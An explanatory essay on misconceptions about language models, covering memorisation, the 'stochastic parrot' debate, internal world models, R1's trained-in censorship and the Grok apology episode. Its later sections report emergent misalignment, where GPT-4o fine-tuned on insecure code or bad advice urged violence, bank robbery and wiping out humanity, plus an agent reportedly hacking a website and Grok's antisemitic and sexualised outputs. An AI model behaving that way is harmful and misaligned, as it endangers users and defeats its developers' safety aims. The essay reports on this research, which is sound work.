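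These rates allow a rough calculation for the Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. The calculation assumes that each rate also holds for a model of this size, although Morris and colleagues, for example, measured theirs on networks at least 400 times smaller. It also assumes that storing text word for word takes 2 bits per token beyond what general patterns supply, and that the model uses its whole capacity for this.

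| Source of the rate | Bits per parameter | Total capacity | Tokens it could hold | Share of training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 3.6 GB | 14.4 billion | 0.10% |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | 2 | 2 GB | 8 billion | 0.05% |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.8 | 0.8 GB | 3.2 billion | 0.02% |

Even at the highest rate, the weights have room for only about a thousandth of the training text, so they can't contain a copy of the web that the model searches. The real share must be smaller, because the model also needs its parameters for grammar, arithmetic and everything else it does. But a thousandth of the training text is 14 billion tokens, or more than 100,000 novels of 130,000 tokens each, so a model can store many books even if it stores only a tiny share of its training text.

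Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with real text, after removing duplicates. As they added more text, the networks memorised less about each passage and relied more on general patterns. With the largest datasets, the networks completed passages from their training text about as often as passages they had never seen. A model can therefore reproduce a short passage exactly without having memorised it. But the web is full of duplicates, and this experiment can't show what happens to a text that appears many times.

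In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested whether 14 models with public weights had memorised any of 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers have used for training. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely, including *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and the first Harry Potter novel, and the researchers got it to produce a near-perfect copy of the Harry Potter novel.

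General patterns can't explain a result like that. Even if a model gives each correct token a probability of 90%, the chance of getting fifty in a row is about 0.5%, and a novel has many thousands of tokens. Cooper and colleagues say that researchers don't fully understand why models memorise some texts and not others. Repetition is a likely reason, and Lin notes that the text models reproduce tends to be boilerplate or famous passages.

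Authors who sue AI companies often describe a model as a giant copying machine, and the companies reply that it contains only statistical correlations. Cooper and colleagues argue that both sides oversimplify. A model's average rate of memorisation is a poor guide to how much of any one book it has memorised, and a finding about one model may not hold for another. Courts are now considering whether a model that has memorised a book legally counts as a copy of it.

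Chiang's comparison to a JPEG fits these measurements better than the table or the database does. A model's capacity is tiny compared with its training text, so it has to lose most of the detail. But a JPEG loses detail fairly evenly across the picture, while Llama 3.1 70B holds a few books almost perfectly and the researchers couldn't recover most of the others in any form. Lin's description of the weights as a "lossy, biased compression" allows for this unevenness. The JPEG comparison also doesn't account for calculation. A blurred photograph can't show anything outside the frame, yet Nanda's network correctly added thousands of pairs of numbers that weren't in its training data.

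### Looking something up and recalling it

A chatbot with web search does look things up. As in the refund example, software carries out the model's request. It passes a query to a search engine and adds passages from the results to the context. The database account describes the search engine fairly well, but the model still composes the reply instead of fetching it, so two people who get the same search results can get different wording.

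Access to a real database can make a language model's answers much more accurate. Lin cites GeneGPT, which lets a language model query the databases of the American National Center for Biotechnology Information. It scored 0.83 on a test of genetics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44.

When a chatbot answers without searching, it relies on its weights and whatever is already in the conversation. The weights contain nothing about events after training, and the user has no source page to check. A search gives the user pages to compare with the reply, but the reply may still be wrong. The search engine may return a bad page. The model may also depart from a good one, because a passage in the context only makes some words more probable than others.

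A model differs most clearly from a database when it has no information to draw on. A database with no record of a person returns no result, but a model always produces a probability for every possible next token, so it can always continue. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the usual format of a conversation. The model had no information about that name, but it continued with "Pickleball" and went on to explain what pickleball is.

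In the normal chat format, the model answered that it couldn't find any record of Batkin. The team traced this to features that are active by default and favour declining to answer. When a question mentions a familiar name, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, other features suppress these default ones and the model answers. The researchers artificially activated the features for familiar names, which made the model answer that Batkin plays chess.

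The same thing can happen without any interference. Anthropic reports that the model sometimes recognises a name but has no other information about the person. The features for familiar names may then suppress the ones for declining to answer, and the model makes up a plausible response.

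## The claim that a model only predicts the next word

A language model does output probabilities for the next token, and pretraining rewards accurate ones. People disagree about whether prediction is all the model does, and about what it therefore can't do. Claude 3.5 Haiku's invented pickleball player looks like good evidence for the next-word account, since the model just continued the sentence with something that sounded plausible.

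### From "parrots" to "autocomplete"

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, gave the account its most famous name. By a language model they meant any system whose training consists of predicting strings of text. Such a system, they wrote, stitches together pieces of language from its training data according to how those pieces tend to combine, "but without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". (A stochastic process is one that involves chance, like the decoder's draw.)

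The parrot metaphor fills only a few lines of a long paper about harm. Much of the rest concerns the energy that training uses, the prejudices in text from the web, and datasets so large that nobody documents what is in them. The parrot passage explains that fluent text makes matters worse because people are used to language that comes from someone with something to tell them, so they read meaning and intent into a machine's output too. Bender and colleagues mention a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after machine translation turned his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, into "attack them" in Hebrew. The metaphor was part of a warning in 2021, but people now often use it to argue that there is little to worry about.

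Journalists tend to prefer "autocomplete", after the phone feature that suggests the next word. In a column for the *Western Standard*, a Canadian news site, Gleb Lisikh calls chatbots "supercharged autocomplete engines". He argues that larger models only get better at mimicry, because "you don't convert a pattern predictor into a truth-seeker by scaling it up". In June 2025 Tyler Austin Harper wrote in *The Atlantic* that models make "statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another", and that they will never understand anything. Kelsey Piper quotes him in a 2026 essay for The Argument, *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, and complains that he keeps citing his article in reply to the claim that AI will soon transform employment.

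### From the task to the method

Lisikh's argument has roughly these steps:

1. Developers train a language model to predict the next token, and it writes one token at a time.
2. A system that does this can draw only on statistics about which words tend to follow which.
3. Statistics of that kind can't amount to reasoning, or to knowledge of what is true.
4. A language model therefore can't reason or know what is true, and enlarging it won't change this.

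The second step doesn't follow from the first. The pretraining loss depends on the probabilities a model produces, not on how it computes them. After "36+59=", a model can lower its loss either by memorising the answer or by adding the numbers.

Some language models fit the second step exactly. An n-gram model counts how often each word follows each short sequence of words, and uses the counts to predict the next word. To continue "The dog chased", it looks up how often "cat", "ball" and "car" came next. Bender and colleagues mention one with 1.8 trillion such sequences. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, performs the same task with attention and 175 billion parameters, and its predictions can depend on words from several paragraphs back. Both count as language models under Bender and colleagues' definition. Because such different methods can perform the same task, knowing that a model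 predicts the next word isn't enough to know how it does so.

*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises the 2021 paper by Bender and colleagues for describing n-gram models when its subject was modern networks. This is a little unfair because, as a reader of the essay pointed out, the paper itself sets out the differences. The essay is more useful for its list of at least seven claims that people make with the phrase "stochastic parrot". Some are about what happens inside a model, and others are about whether society should hold it accountable for what it writes. Either side in a debate can lose the argument about one claim and move to another without noticing.

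Scott Alexander compares training to evolution in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Evolution selected human brains for survival and reproduction, but someone working on a maths problem isn't thinking about either, and a monk can choose celibacy. Alexander adds learning as a level between evolution and thought. According to a theory called predictive coding, the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input and correcting its mistakes. If so, people are also predictors in how they learn, but they still do sums by carrying the one. Neuroscientists disagree about how much of the brain this theory explains, but the comparison with evolution doesn't depend on it.

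He uses the line break as an example of what prediction can involve. In a text with lines of equal width, a break comes when the next word won't fit. To predict one, a model has to track how many characters the current line contains and compare this with the usual width, although its tokens aren't labelled with their lengths. Researchers at Anthropic found that Claude represents such quantities as positions on curves that wind through six dimensions, and compares them by rotating one curve against another. This is literally next-token prediction, and the method has much in common with the way Nanda's small network added numbers on circles.

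Bender dislikes comparisons between people and language models. People often ask her how they can know that she isn't a stochastic parrot herself, and Bender (2024) writes that she won't talk to anyone who refuses to "posit my humanity as a basic axiom". But Alexander's argument assumes that humans think. He argues that they do so even though evolution selected them for something else, so a description of the process that selected or trained a system can't by itself rule out that the system thinks.

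In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* (2025), Hussain, Mata and Wulff use the term "Justaism" for arguments that rely on the word "just". They object that people who dismiss models this way don't specify which critical capacity is missing, or show that it is. People can make a similar argument without mentioning word prediction. In spiked's *What everyone gets wrong about AI* (2026), Norman Lewis responds to reports that an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian health-service website by arguing that the goals of such systems are "merely specified 'success conditions' created by software engineers". Engineers do specify the conditions for success in training, but knowing those conditions doesn't tell us what a network does to meet them, just as knowing that a model predicts the next word doesn't tell us how it does so.

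Refuting this bad argument against reasoning in language models doesn't show that they reason. A network could meet its training objective by a shallow method, and Bender and colleagues had evidence that some did. They cite Niven and Kao (2019), who tested whether BERT, a Google model, could follow short arguments. BERT scored 77%, close to the score of untrained people, but it relied heavily on cues such as the presence of "not" in an answer. When Niven and Kao rewrote the test so that the cues no longer helped, its score fell to about 50%, the same as guessing. This finding about one early model's method doesn't follow from the fact that BERT predicts words, and it doesn't automatically apply to later models.

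### Training on results

The first step of the argument has also become less accurate. *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*, in The New Atlantis, observed that, starting with ChatGPT, developers had adopted techniques that "combust the notion of pure next-word prediction of Internet text". For her essay in The Argument, Piper installed GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that has had only pretraining, and typed "who was the president in 1880". The model continued "and the first president ever to resign under fire", as if she had begun a sentence in a history book. When she added an instruction to answer in iambic pentameter, it treated those words as more text to continue. A current chatbot answers the question, and does so in verse if asked.

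Piper concludes that almost all the intelligent behaviour of chatbots comes from training after the predictor is built. Her experiment can't show this, because GPT-2 not only lacks that later training but is also tiny by today's standards, a weakness she partly admits. A fair test would compare a large pretrained model with its own post-trained version. She also points out that a chatbot can write deliberately surprising sentences on request, but this is consistent with producing the likeliest text, because a surprising sentence is the likely continuation of a request for one.

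One of her readers objects that models are next-token predictors at every stage, since fine-tuning only shifts the probabilities and most of the information was already in the pretrained model. Models do still output next-token probabilities after fine-tuning, and the reader is plausibly right about the information. But "prediction" is a strange word for training on rewards, because the model has no existing text to predict.

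Downes (2026) relays Garrin McGoldrick's comparison of two hypothetical chess systems. The first learns from grandmasters' games and outputs the move a grandmaster would most likely make. The second learns partly from its own games and outputs the move with the best chance of winning. Both take in a position and produce the next move, but it would be odd to call the second a next-move predictor. The first would also reproduce the grandmasters' usual mistakes, which the second is not designed to do.

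DeepMind built something close to this pair for the game of Go, as Silver, Huang and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2016. They first trained a network on about 30 million positions to predict the moves of strong human players, and it predicted 57% of the moves correctly. They then copied its weights and trained the copy further by having it play against earlier versions of itself, with a reward for winning. Both networks output a probability for each legal move. The copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games.

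Chatbots have a similar history, because they start as imitators and then train on results. The comparison is looser, however, because the reward is often a person's opinion of an answer instead of a win, and a penalty often keeps the chatbot close to the reference model. Imitation may therefore shape a chatbot's essays more than its code, which either passes the tests or fails.

### Form and meaning

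Defenders of the parrot metaphor have a better argument based on the training data than the one that a model "only" predicts the next word. Bender and colleagues regard a language as a system that pairs forms, such as written marks, with meanings. They argue that because the training text contains only the forms, a model never has access to meaning, however well it predicts.

Bender and Alexander Koller had illustrated this in 2020 with a thought experiment that Weil describes in a profile of Bender for *New York* magazine. Two English speakers live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus that has never seen the islands taps the cable and learns to predict one islander's replies. It then cuts the cable and replies in that person's place. Small talk goes well, but then the other islander meets a bear, has only some sticks, and asks how to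 use them as a weapon. The octopus has never come across bears or sticks, so it has no useful reply.

How far the octopus example applies to a language model depends on the model's training text. The octopus had read only two people's chat, whereas a large model's training text includes a great deal about bears and sticks. Bender and Koller also argued that no pure language model could complete "Three plus five equals", but OpenAI reported in the same year that GPT-3, which had only been pretrained, could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly.

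One possible reply is that a correct answer doesn't prove that a model grasps meaning. That position is defensible in the philosophy of language, but if a model could perform at any level without grasping meaning, then the lack of meaning doesn't limit its performance. Bender (2023), in a lecture at a children's hospital in Toronto, said that language models mimic the use of language without understanding it, and that there are "almost no appropriate use cases for this technology". To get from the first claim to the second, she needs to show that the tasks require understanding in her sense.

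segyges, in *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, presses defenders on the scope of the argument. If it covers only systems that learn by predicting strings, it no longer covers the leading models, which also train on images and on rewards. If it is meant to cover those too, its premise that they have access to form alone is false. The essay takes the programming language Java as an example. Models now seem to have access to the meaning of Java, and segyges allows that this could even support the theory that meaning needs *grounding*, a connection between words and the things they stand for. When developers run a model's code and reward it for passing tests, they give it a connection of this kind. Grounding would then be something developers can supply to some degree, and its absence wouldn't be a permanent limit.

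Bender and colleagues have another objection that none of this answers. In a footnote, they suggest that one way to recognise real communicative intent is to ask whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. A doctor who gives wrong advice can face consequences for it. No discovery about the inside of a network could settle whether anyone is accountable in this way for a chatbot's advice. The objection gives users a good reason to care who is accountable for a chatbot's errors, but it is not evidence about how capable the chatbot is.

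### A board inside a network

Experiments can partly answer whether a network can recover facts about a world from form alone, and a board game allows a clean test. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, four of which are occupied at the start. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, so a list of the squares played doesn't directly give the colour of each disc.

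The researchers trained a network on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares in the order of play, with each square represented by an arbitrary token. The network received no rules or picture of a board, and was trained only to predict the next token. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move only about 0.01% of the time. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another network without any of the games that began with one particular opening move, nearly a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on the excluded games was only about 0.02%.

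Making legal moves doesn't prove that the network represents the board internally. The team therefore trained a *probe*, a small separate network, to predict each square's state (black, white or empty) from the main network's internal numbers. It got about 1.7% of the squares wrong. The same kind of probe got about 26% wrong on a network with random weights, so most of the probe's success came from what the main network had learned, not from the probe itself.

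Information can be present in a network without affecting its predictions. So the researchers edited the internal numbers until the probe read a different board, with one disc changed, and looked at which moves the network then predicted. If the network used the board, its predictions should have matched the legal moves on the edited one. They nearly did, with an average of 0.12 mistakes across 1,000 test cases, compared with 2.68 without the edits. The edits worked equally well for boards that no legal game could produce, which can't have appeared in the training data.

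This experiment directly contradicts the second step of Lisikh's argument. The network was trained only to predict the next token in a sequence, and it came to use a representation of what the sequences described. In 2023 Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that this representation was simpler than it had seemed. They could read it with a much simpler probe once they labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move, instead of by colour.

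It is less clear how far the result extends to language. The moves of an Othello game determine the board completely, whereas a news report leaves out most details of the event it describes. The network also doesn't seem to update its board by a single rule. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 analysis on LessWrong, traced much of the computation to neurons that each respond to a particular arrangement of squares. Nikankin and colleagues found something similar for arithmetic in language models.

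### The rhyme before the line

Attention carries information forward through a text, so training adjusts the computation at each position to improve predictions of later words as well as the next one. This is a reason to doubt that a model deals with each word only when it gets there, as the word "next" suggests.

Rhyming verse is a good test of whether a model plans ahead, because a poet who thinks of the rhyme only at the end of the line may find that nothing fits. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a second line to rhyme with it. The model wrote, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. The team had expected the model to improvise until the last word.

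The team then suppressed the features for "rabbit" at that point, and the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme changed as well as the rhyme, so the early activity had been shaping the whole line. When the team added features for "green", which doesn't rhyme, the model wrote a line about a garden that led naturally to "green". Across a set of other poems, an added word appeared in its intended place about 70% of the time. The team found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems it examined, though its method may have missed some.

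Machine Pareidolia's *The Cathedral and the Stones*, a blog post against the next-word account, relies heavily on this work. One reader objected that the evidence had not been peer-reviewed and came from the manufacturer, which profits if people think its models are sophisticated. That is a reasonable worry about a single case study on a model whose weights are private.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues presented *What's the plan?* at ICLR, a peer-reviewed conference, in 2026. According to Machine Pareidolia's summary, they tested several families of models, some with as few as a billion parameters. They used a simpler technique than Anthropic's, adding a list of numbers to a model's internal activity at the end of a line. This could steer the next line towards a particular rhyme, and the words before the rhyme also changed. The same method worked on answers to questions. The post repeats the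 claim that such planning is "universal", which no sample of models can establish, but the effect clearly isn't limited to Claude.

"Planning" here means that a word several places ahead influences the words before it. These experiments are not evidence that models have schemes that unfold over days. The model looked ahead because predicting verse well requires it, as a supporter of the next-word account could point out. But this is also why the argument from "only" fails, because training for prediction can produce whatever helps with prediction.

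### Where the training task shows through

Alexander's comparison with evolution also suggests that pretraining could leave lasting traces in a model. Natural selection doesn't dictate people's thoughts, but it has left them with a taste for sugar that is bad for their health now that sugar is plentiful. If pretraining has a similar effect, someone who knows the training task should be able to predict where a model will go wrong.

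In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a system trained to predict the next word should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood ought to make no difference. (Autoregression means predicting each item in a sequence from the ones before it.) One of their tests was a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "stay" becomes "fgnl". To decode a message, one moves each letter back, and the procedure is the same for an ordinary sentence as for a bizarre one.

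GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. How common the task was also mattered. GPT-4 did much better with a shift of 13, which people on the internet have long used to hide jokes and spoilers, than with a shift of 12, although the two are equally hard. It also counted letters more accurately when the total was a number common in text, such as 30, than when it was a less common one, such as 29.

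These results are the best evidence for the next-word account. It correctly predicted failures that few people would have guessed from GPT-4's general ability. The stored-answers account gives no reason to expect them, and a person who can decode one sentence can decode the other. The results also give users who ask for something unusual, such as a quotation with one word deliberately altered, a reason to check whether the model has restored the usual version.

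But GPT-4 still decoded 13% of the unlikely sentences, which suggests that it carried out some of the procedure, imperfectly, and that the likelihood of the answer then helped or hindered it, an influence the researchers call "embers". If it had simply produced likely sentences, it would have decoded almost none of the unlikely ones, because there are so many to choose from. The results therefore don't show that GPT-4 had only word statistics to go on.

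Training on results weakened the effect of an answer's probability on accuracy in one later model, but did not remove it. In 2024 the same group tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained with rewards to write out long chains of reasoning before it answers. It did far better than earlier models overall, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. But on the shift cipher, its accuracy still ranged from 92% for the most likely answers to 47% for the least likely, and it used more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable. Since o1-preview dates from September 2024, its scores are a poor guide to the size of the gap in current models, but they show that a model trained on results can keep habits it learned from imitating text.

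### Accurate orbits and the wrong law

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, accepts that a system may need an internal model of the world but denies that language models build good ones. In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, he says such a model must be stable enough to trust but can be incomplete. For example, a reader following a children's story about a lost wallet keeps track of the people and objects without knowing every detail.

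Physics offers a strict test of this, because the right model is known. Kepler could predict where the planets would be from the shapes of their orbits. Newton's law of gravity explained those orbits, as well as tides and falling apples. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts orbits would learn anything like Newton's law. They trained one to predict each next position of planets in millions of simulated solar systems, and it became very accurate.

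The researchers then trained the network a little further on a new task, which was to output the force acting on a planet. A network that had based its predictions on Newton's law should learn this from a few examples, because it would already be calculating the force. This network did badly. The researchers used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its answers, and the result made no physical sense. The program also returned a different formula for a different sample of solar systems, whereas Newton's law, by which the force rises with the two masses and falls with the square of the distance, is the same everywhere. The researchers concluded that the network had learned rules of thumb that were good for predicting positions and little else.

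The network tested was small and trained only on orbits, whereas a chatbot's training data includes Newton's law many times. The test also measures what a network readily applies to a new task, and the network may represent more than that. Still, the result is fair evidence against the claim that a system which predicts well enough must have understood the process behind its data.

Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on networks trained on Othello, training them a little further to reconstruct the whole board. The reconstructions often had discs of the wrong colour, but the wrong boards tended to allow the same legal moves as the right ones. The networks had kept what they needed to predict the next move and were less accurate about the rest. Li's probes, which were trained on far more examples, could still recover nearly every square. A network may therefore represent much of the world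 its data describe but use that information unevenly, so good predictions on familiar questions are weak evidence of how it will do on a different kind of question.

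## The belief that a model is an ordinary program or a person

A third of Searchlight's respondents thought that chatbots learn to write from rules that programmers wrote. Most software does follow such rules. If a payroll program miscalculates overtime, a programmer can find the faulty line and fix it without changing anything else. People who think of a language model as an ordinary program expect the same of it, so they assume that every bad answer comes from a line that somebody wrote.

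### What people write and what training sets

Engineers write a chatbot's training code. The company writes its standing instructions, known as the *system prompt*, which software places in the context before the user's question. The company also sets up filters outside the model. But nobody writes the model's weights by hand. The file for an 8-billion-parameter model contains eight billion numbers, with no written rules about subjects such as grammar or refunds.

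Some people who know that models learn from data hold a subtler version of the program account. They think a model has a neutral core learned from text, and that safety training is a filter the company could remove. Lin counts this as one of the six misconceptions, because post-training changes the model itself. Even before post-training, the model isn't neutral, because the pretraining text reflects the norms and omissions of the people who wrote and selected it.

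### Refusals in the weights of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1 is a good test of the filter idea because anyone can download its weights and run them without the company's app. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) looked for questions that R1 avoids and other models don't. They took 96 sensitive topics from an archive of material deleted from the Chinese internet and collected questions about them from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. Most models refuse to help with weapons or hacking, so the researchers dropped every question that any of three other models flagged as unsafe. This left about 10,030 English questions.

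R1 openly refused only 2.7% of these. To the other 97.3% it gave a standard statement favourable to China. When the researchers asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for instance, it replied that Taiwan has always been part of China. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it skipped this step in both kinds of reply. The app's filters can't explain this behaviour, which persists when people run the model privately. (The percentages don't show how often R1 avoids political questions in general, because the researchers kept only questions that it avoided.)

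*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a second pattern, in which R1's reasoning contains more of the prompt's key terms than its final answer does. This held for nearly all of the 99 heavily censored topics it examined. Some of the difference may come from length, since the reasoning is often longer than the answer. Naseh and colleagues would have missed such replies, because they counted only those without reasoning.

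Lin describes two outside groups that reduced the refusals. One trained R1 further on factual answers to the suppressed questions, and the other found and removed the parameters most associated with censorship. Both report that the model kept most of its other abilities. People can therefore undo some of this training, as the filter idea implies, but these groups did so by changing the weights again, and the result is another trained model rather than a neutral original.

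### Narrow training with broad effects

In a well-organised program, a change to one function leaves unrelated functions alone. Betley and colleagues found that training a language model on one narrow task can change its behaviour on unrelated ones. They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. The model suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*.

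According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect didn't appear in control experiments that used secure code, or insecure code framed as educational, for training. Flawed code alone was evidently not enough to cause the effect, and the context in which the model learned to write it also mattered.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice on eight subjects, including health, law and personal finance. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank. Training on subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than training on absurd advice.

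The OpenAI team also tested the idea that bad examples act only by removing a safety filter and exposing the behaviour underneath. If that were so, a model that never had safety training should already behave badly. A version of GPT-4o without such training scored 7% on the test of misalignment, because of failings in a few narrow areas. After training on bad advice, it misbehaved about as broadly as the ordinary version did, so the advice must have changed something other than a safety filter. But in a parallel experiment that used rewards, a version of o3-mini without safety training ended up worse than the standard one, so safety training may offer some protection.

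The size of the effect varies enormously between models. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on thirteen datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour on subjects outside the training data. For each kind, they calculated

Δ = (r_after − r_before) / (1 − r_before)

where r is the share of answers that show the behaviour. A rise from 20% to 60% gives 0.5, because the model has moved half of the way from 20% to 100%. The average was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B, 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Some of Ministral's shift may be lost ability, since its scores on ordinary tests also fell. Qwen's near-zero result may have a technical cause, because the training method adjusted less of that model's unusual design. On the eight questions that most studies use, the insecure code produced almost no misaligned answers when averaged over the eight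 models.

It is also uncertain how easily developers can reverse the damage. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the misalignment in a model trained on insecure code. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first saw another model recover even faster, after about 40 examples of good financial advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and a second round of bad advice could misalign the model again.

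Developers can correct a model's behaviour by training it further or by experimenting on its weights, but they must then test for side effects in areas that seem unrelated. They can't correct the weights line by line, as a programmer would correct ordinary code, though that approach suits other parts of the product much better.

### Instructions that a company can edit

In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X and called itself "MechaHitler". The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that xAI blamed the system prompt and not the underlying model. The New Arab quotes some of the instructions, which were to "reply to the post just like a human" and not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. The company apologised in its own name and said it had modified the system.

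The program account fits this explanation well, since people wrote a text that had a bad effect and could edit it. But the word "MechaHitler" could appear without anyone at xAI writing it. An instruction to be blunt produces different posts from different models, so its effect depends on the model's weights as well as the instruction's wording. Testing an edited prompt is therefore more like testing a newly trained model than checking the wording of a rule.

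### An apology written to order

Six months later, many readers had the impression that xAI had apologised for another scandal, when it had not. On 28 December 2025 Grok generated a sexualised image of two young girls at a user's request. Ball (2026) reports in *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* that when Reuters asked xAI for comment, it received the company's stock reply, "legacy media lies". But the reporters also saw a post from Grok's account, addressed "Dear Community", that expressed deep regret and blamed "a failure in safeguards". They apparently took it for a fuller statement from the company. Reuters used the post in a story and its headline, both of which it later amended, and other outlets seem to have adapted the story.

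Grok had written the post because a user asked for a "heartfelt apology". Another user asked for a "defiant non-apology" and got one. It was signed "Unapologetically, Grok", according to *No, Grok can't really "apologize" for posting non-consensual sexual images*. Neither post was evidence of what xAI thought or was doing. IBTimes UK's *Grok Issues Apologies After Generating Sexualised Images of Minors, Admitting 'Safeguard Failures'* called the first post a formal apology and dated it 28 December, although the post it reproduced is dated 1 January.

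Parker Molloy collected the headlines in a newsletter. CNBC reported that Grok said it was "urgently fixing" the problem, and Newsweek ran a headline saying that Grok "Apologizes". In *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* (2026), Molloy argues that this wording implied to readers that someone at xAI had found the fault and was dealing with it. She thinks the company's dismissive reply should have been the story.

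The reporters who wrote these headlines may not have thought that Grok felt remorse. Ball suggests that they saw what they expected to see, an official-looking statement from an official-looking account. A reporter could mistake Grok's output for an official statement while thinking of Grok as just a program through which xAI publishes its views. But verbs in the headlines such as "says" and "apologizes" describe Grok as a person, and they made the mistake hard for readers to notice.

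### The case against human-like wording

Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, want writers to avoid such verbs altogether. They object to "think", "understand" and "reasoning", and to "ignore", since only something that can pay attention can ignore. They would not say that a chatbot "lied" or that a user "asked" it something, because both words imply an intention to communicate. They draw on the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who warned in 1976 about programmers who label a piece of code "UNDERSTAND" and then believe that it understands. He advised them to call it "G0034" instead and see whether they could still convince anyone that it did.

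Bender and Inie give two main reasons to avoid human-like words. These words oversell the systems, which leads people to trust them too much. They also put the machine "in the driver's seat", so the sentence leaves out the people who build and use it. Bender and Inie suggest describing what people use a system for, and its inputs and outputs. A writer would say what a model is "good for" instead of "good at".

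The second reason is very strong in the Grok case, where the wording hid that xAI had said nothing. But Bender and Inie apply it too widely when they object to "ChatGPT helps the students" because it treats the software as an agent. People also say that a medicine helps patients or a bridge carries traffic, without concluding that the bridge is accountable. The danger is greatest with verbs such as "apologise", "admit" and "promise", because these commit the speaker to something.

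Even careful writers find these words hard to avoid. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok's "apology"* (2026) said that Grok had "admitted" generating the images before pointing out that a user had requested the apology and that xAI hadn't posted it. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology, told Ball that she searches her drafts for every use of "AI" to make sure it isn't a noun.

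### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed the best-known defence of words such as "goal" and "belief" decades before the first large language models. Someone who takes what he called the *intentional stance* treats a thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Dennett contrasted this with the physical stance, which relies on the laws of physics, and the design stance, which relies on what a thing's makers designed it to do. A person playing against a chess computer can't calculate the state of every circuit, but can ask which move would best help it to win.

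The intentional stance is only worth taking if it improves predictions. Dennett pointed out that saying a lectern wants to stay where it is tells us nothing we didn't already know. He also held that anything whose behaviour the stance reliably predicts really does have beliefs, but people can use the stance without accepting that claim.

By this standard, "plan" was a useful word for what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it wrote rhyming verse, because it correctly implied that suppressing the intended rhyme would also change the words before it. "Apologise" is a poor word for what Grok did. Someone who sincerely regrets an act doesn't usually write a defiant refusal to apologise because a stranger asks for one. The request predicted each of Grok's posts much better than any supposed remorse did.

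Researchers disagree about how often human-like terms pass this kind of test. In the position paper *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) examine studies of deception, sycophancy and emergent misalignment. They argue that vague concepts, fragile datasets and weak tests of causes have led researchers to read too much into models' behaviour. They propose standards for evidence that would let researchers keep using a term such as "deception" where experiments support it.

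### The assistant as a learned character

A theory from Anthropic suggests what the human-like words could refer to. In pretraining, a network learns to continue novels, interviews and forum arguments, so it has to predict what many different people would write. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares the network to an author and the chatbot's "Assistant" to one of the author's characters, which post-training selects and refines. On this view, it makes sense to attribute beliefs and goals to the Assistant, much as readers do with a character in a story, though it may be a mistake to attribute them to the network.

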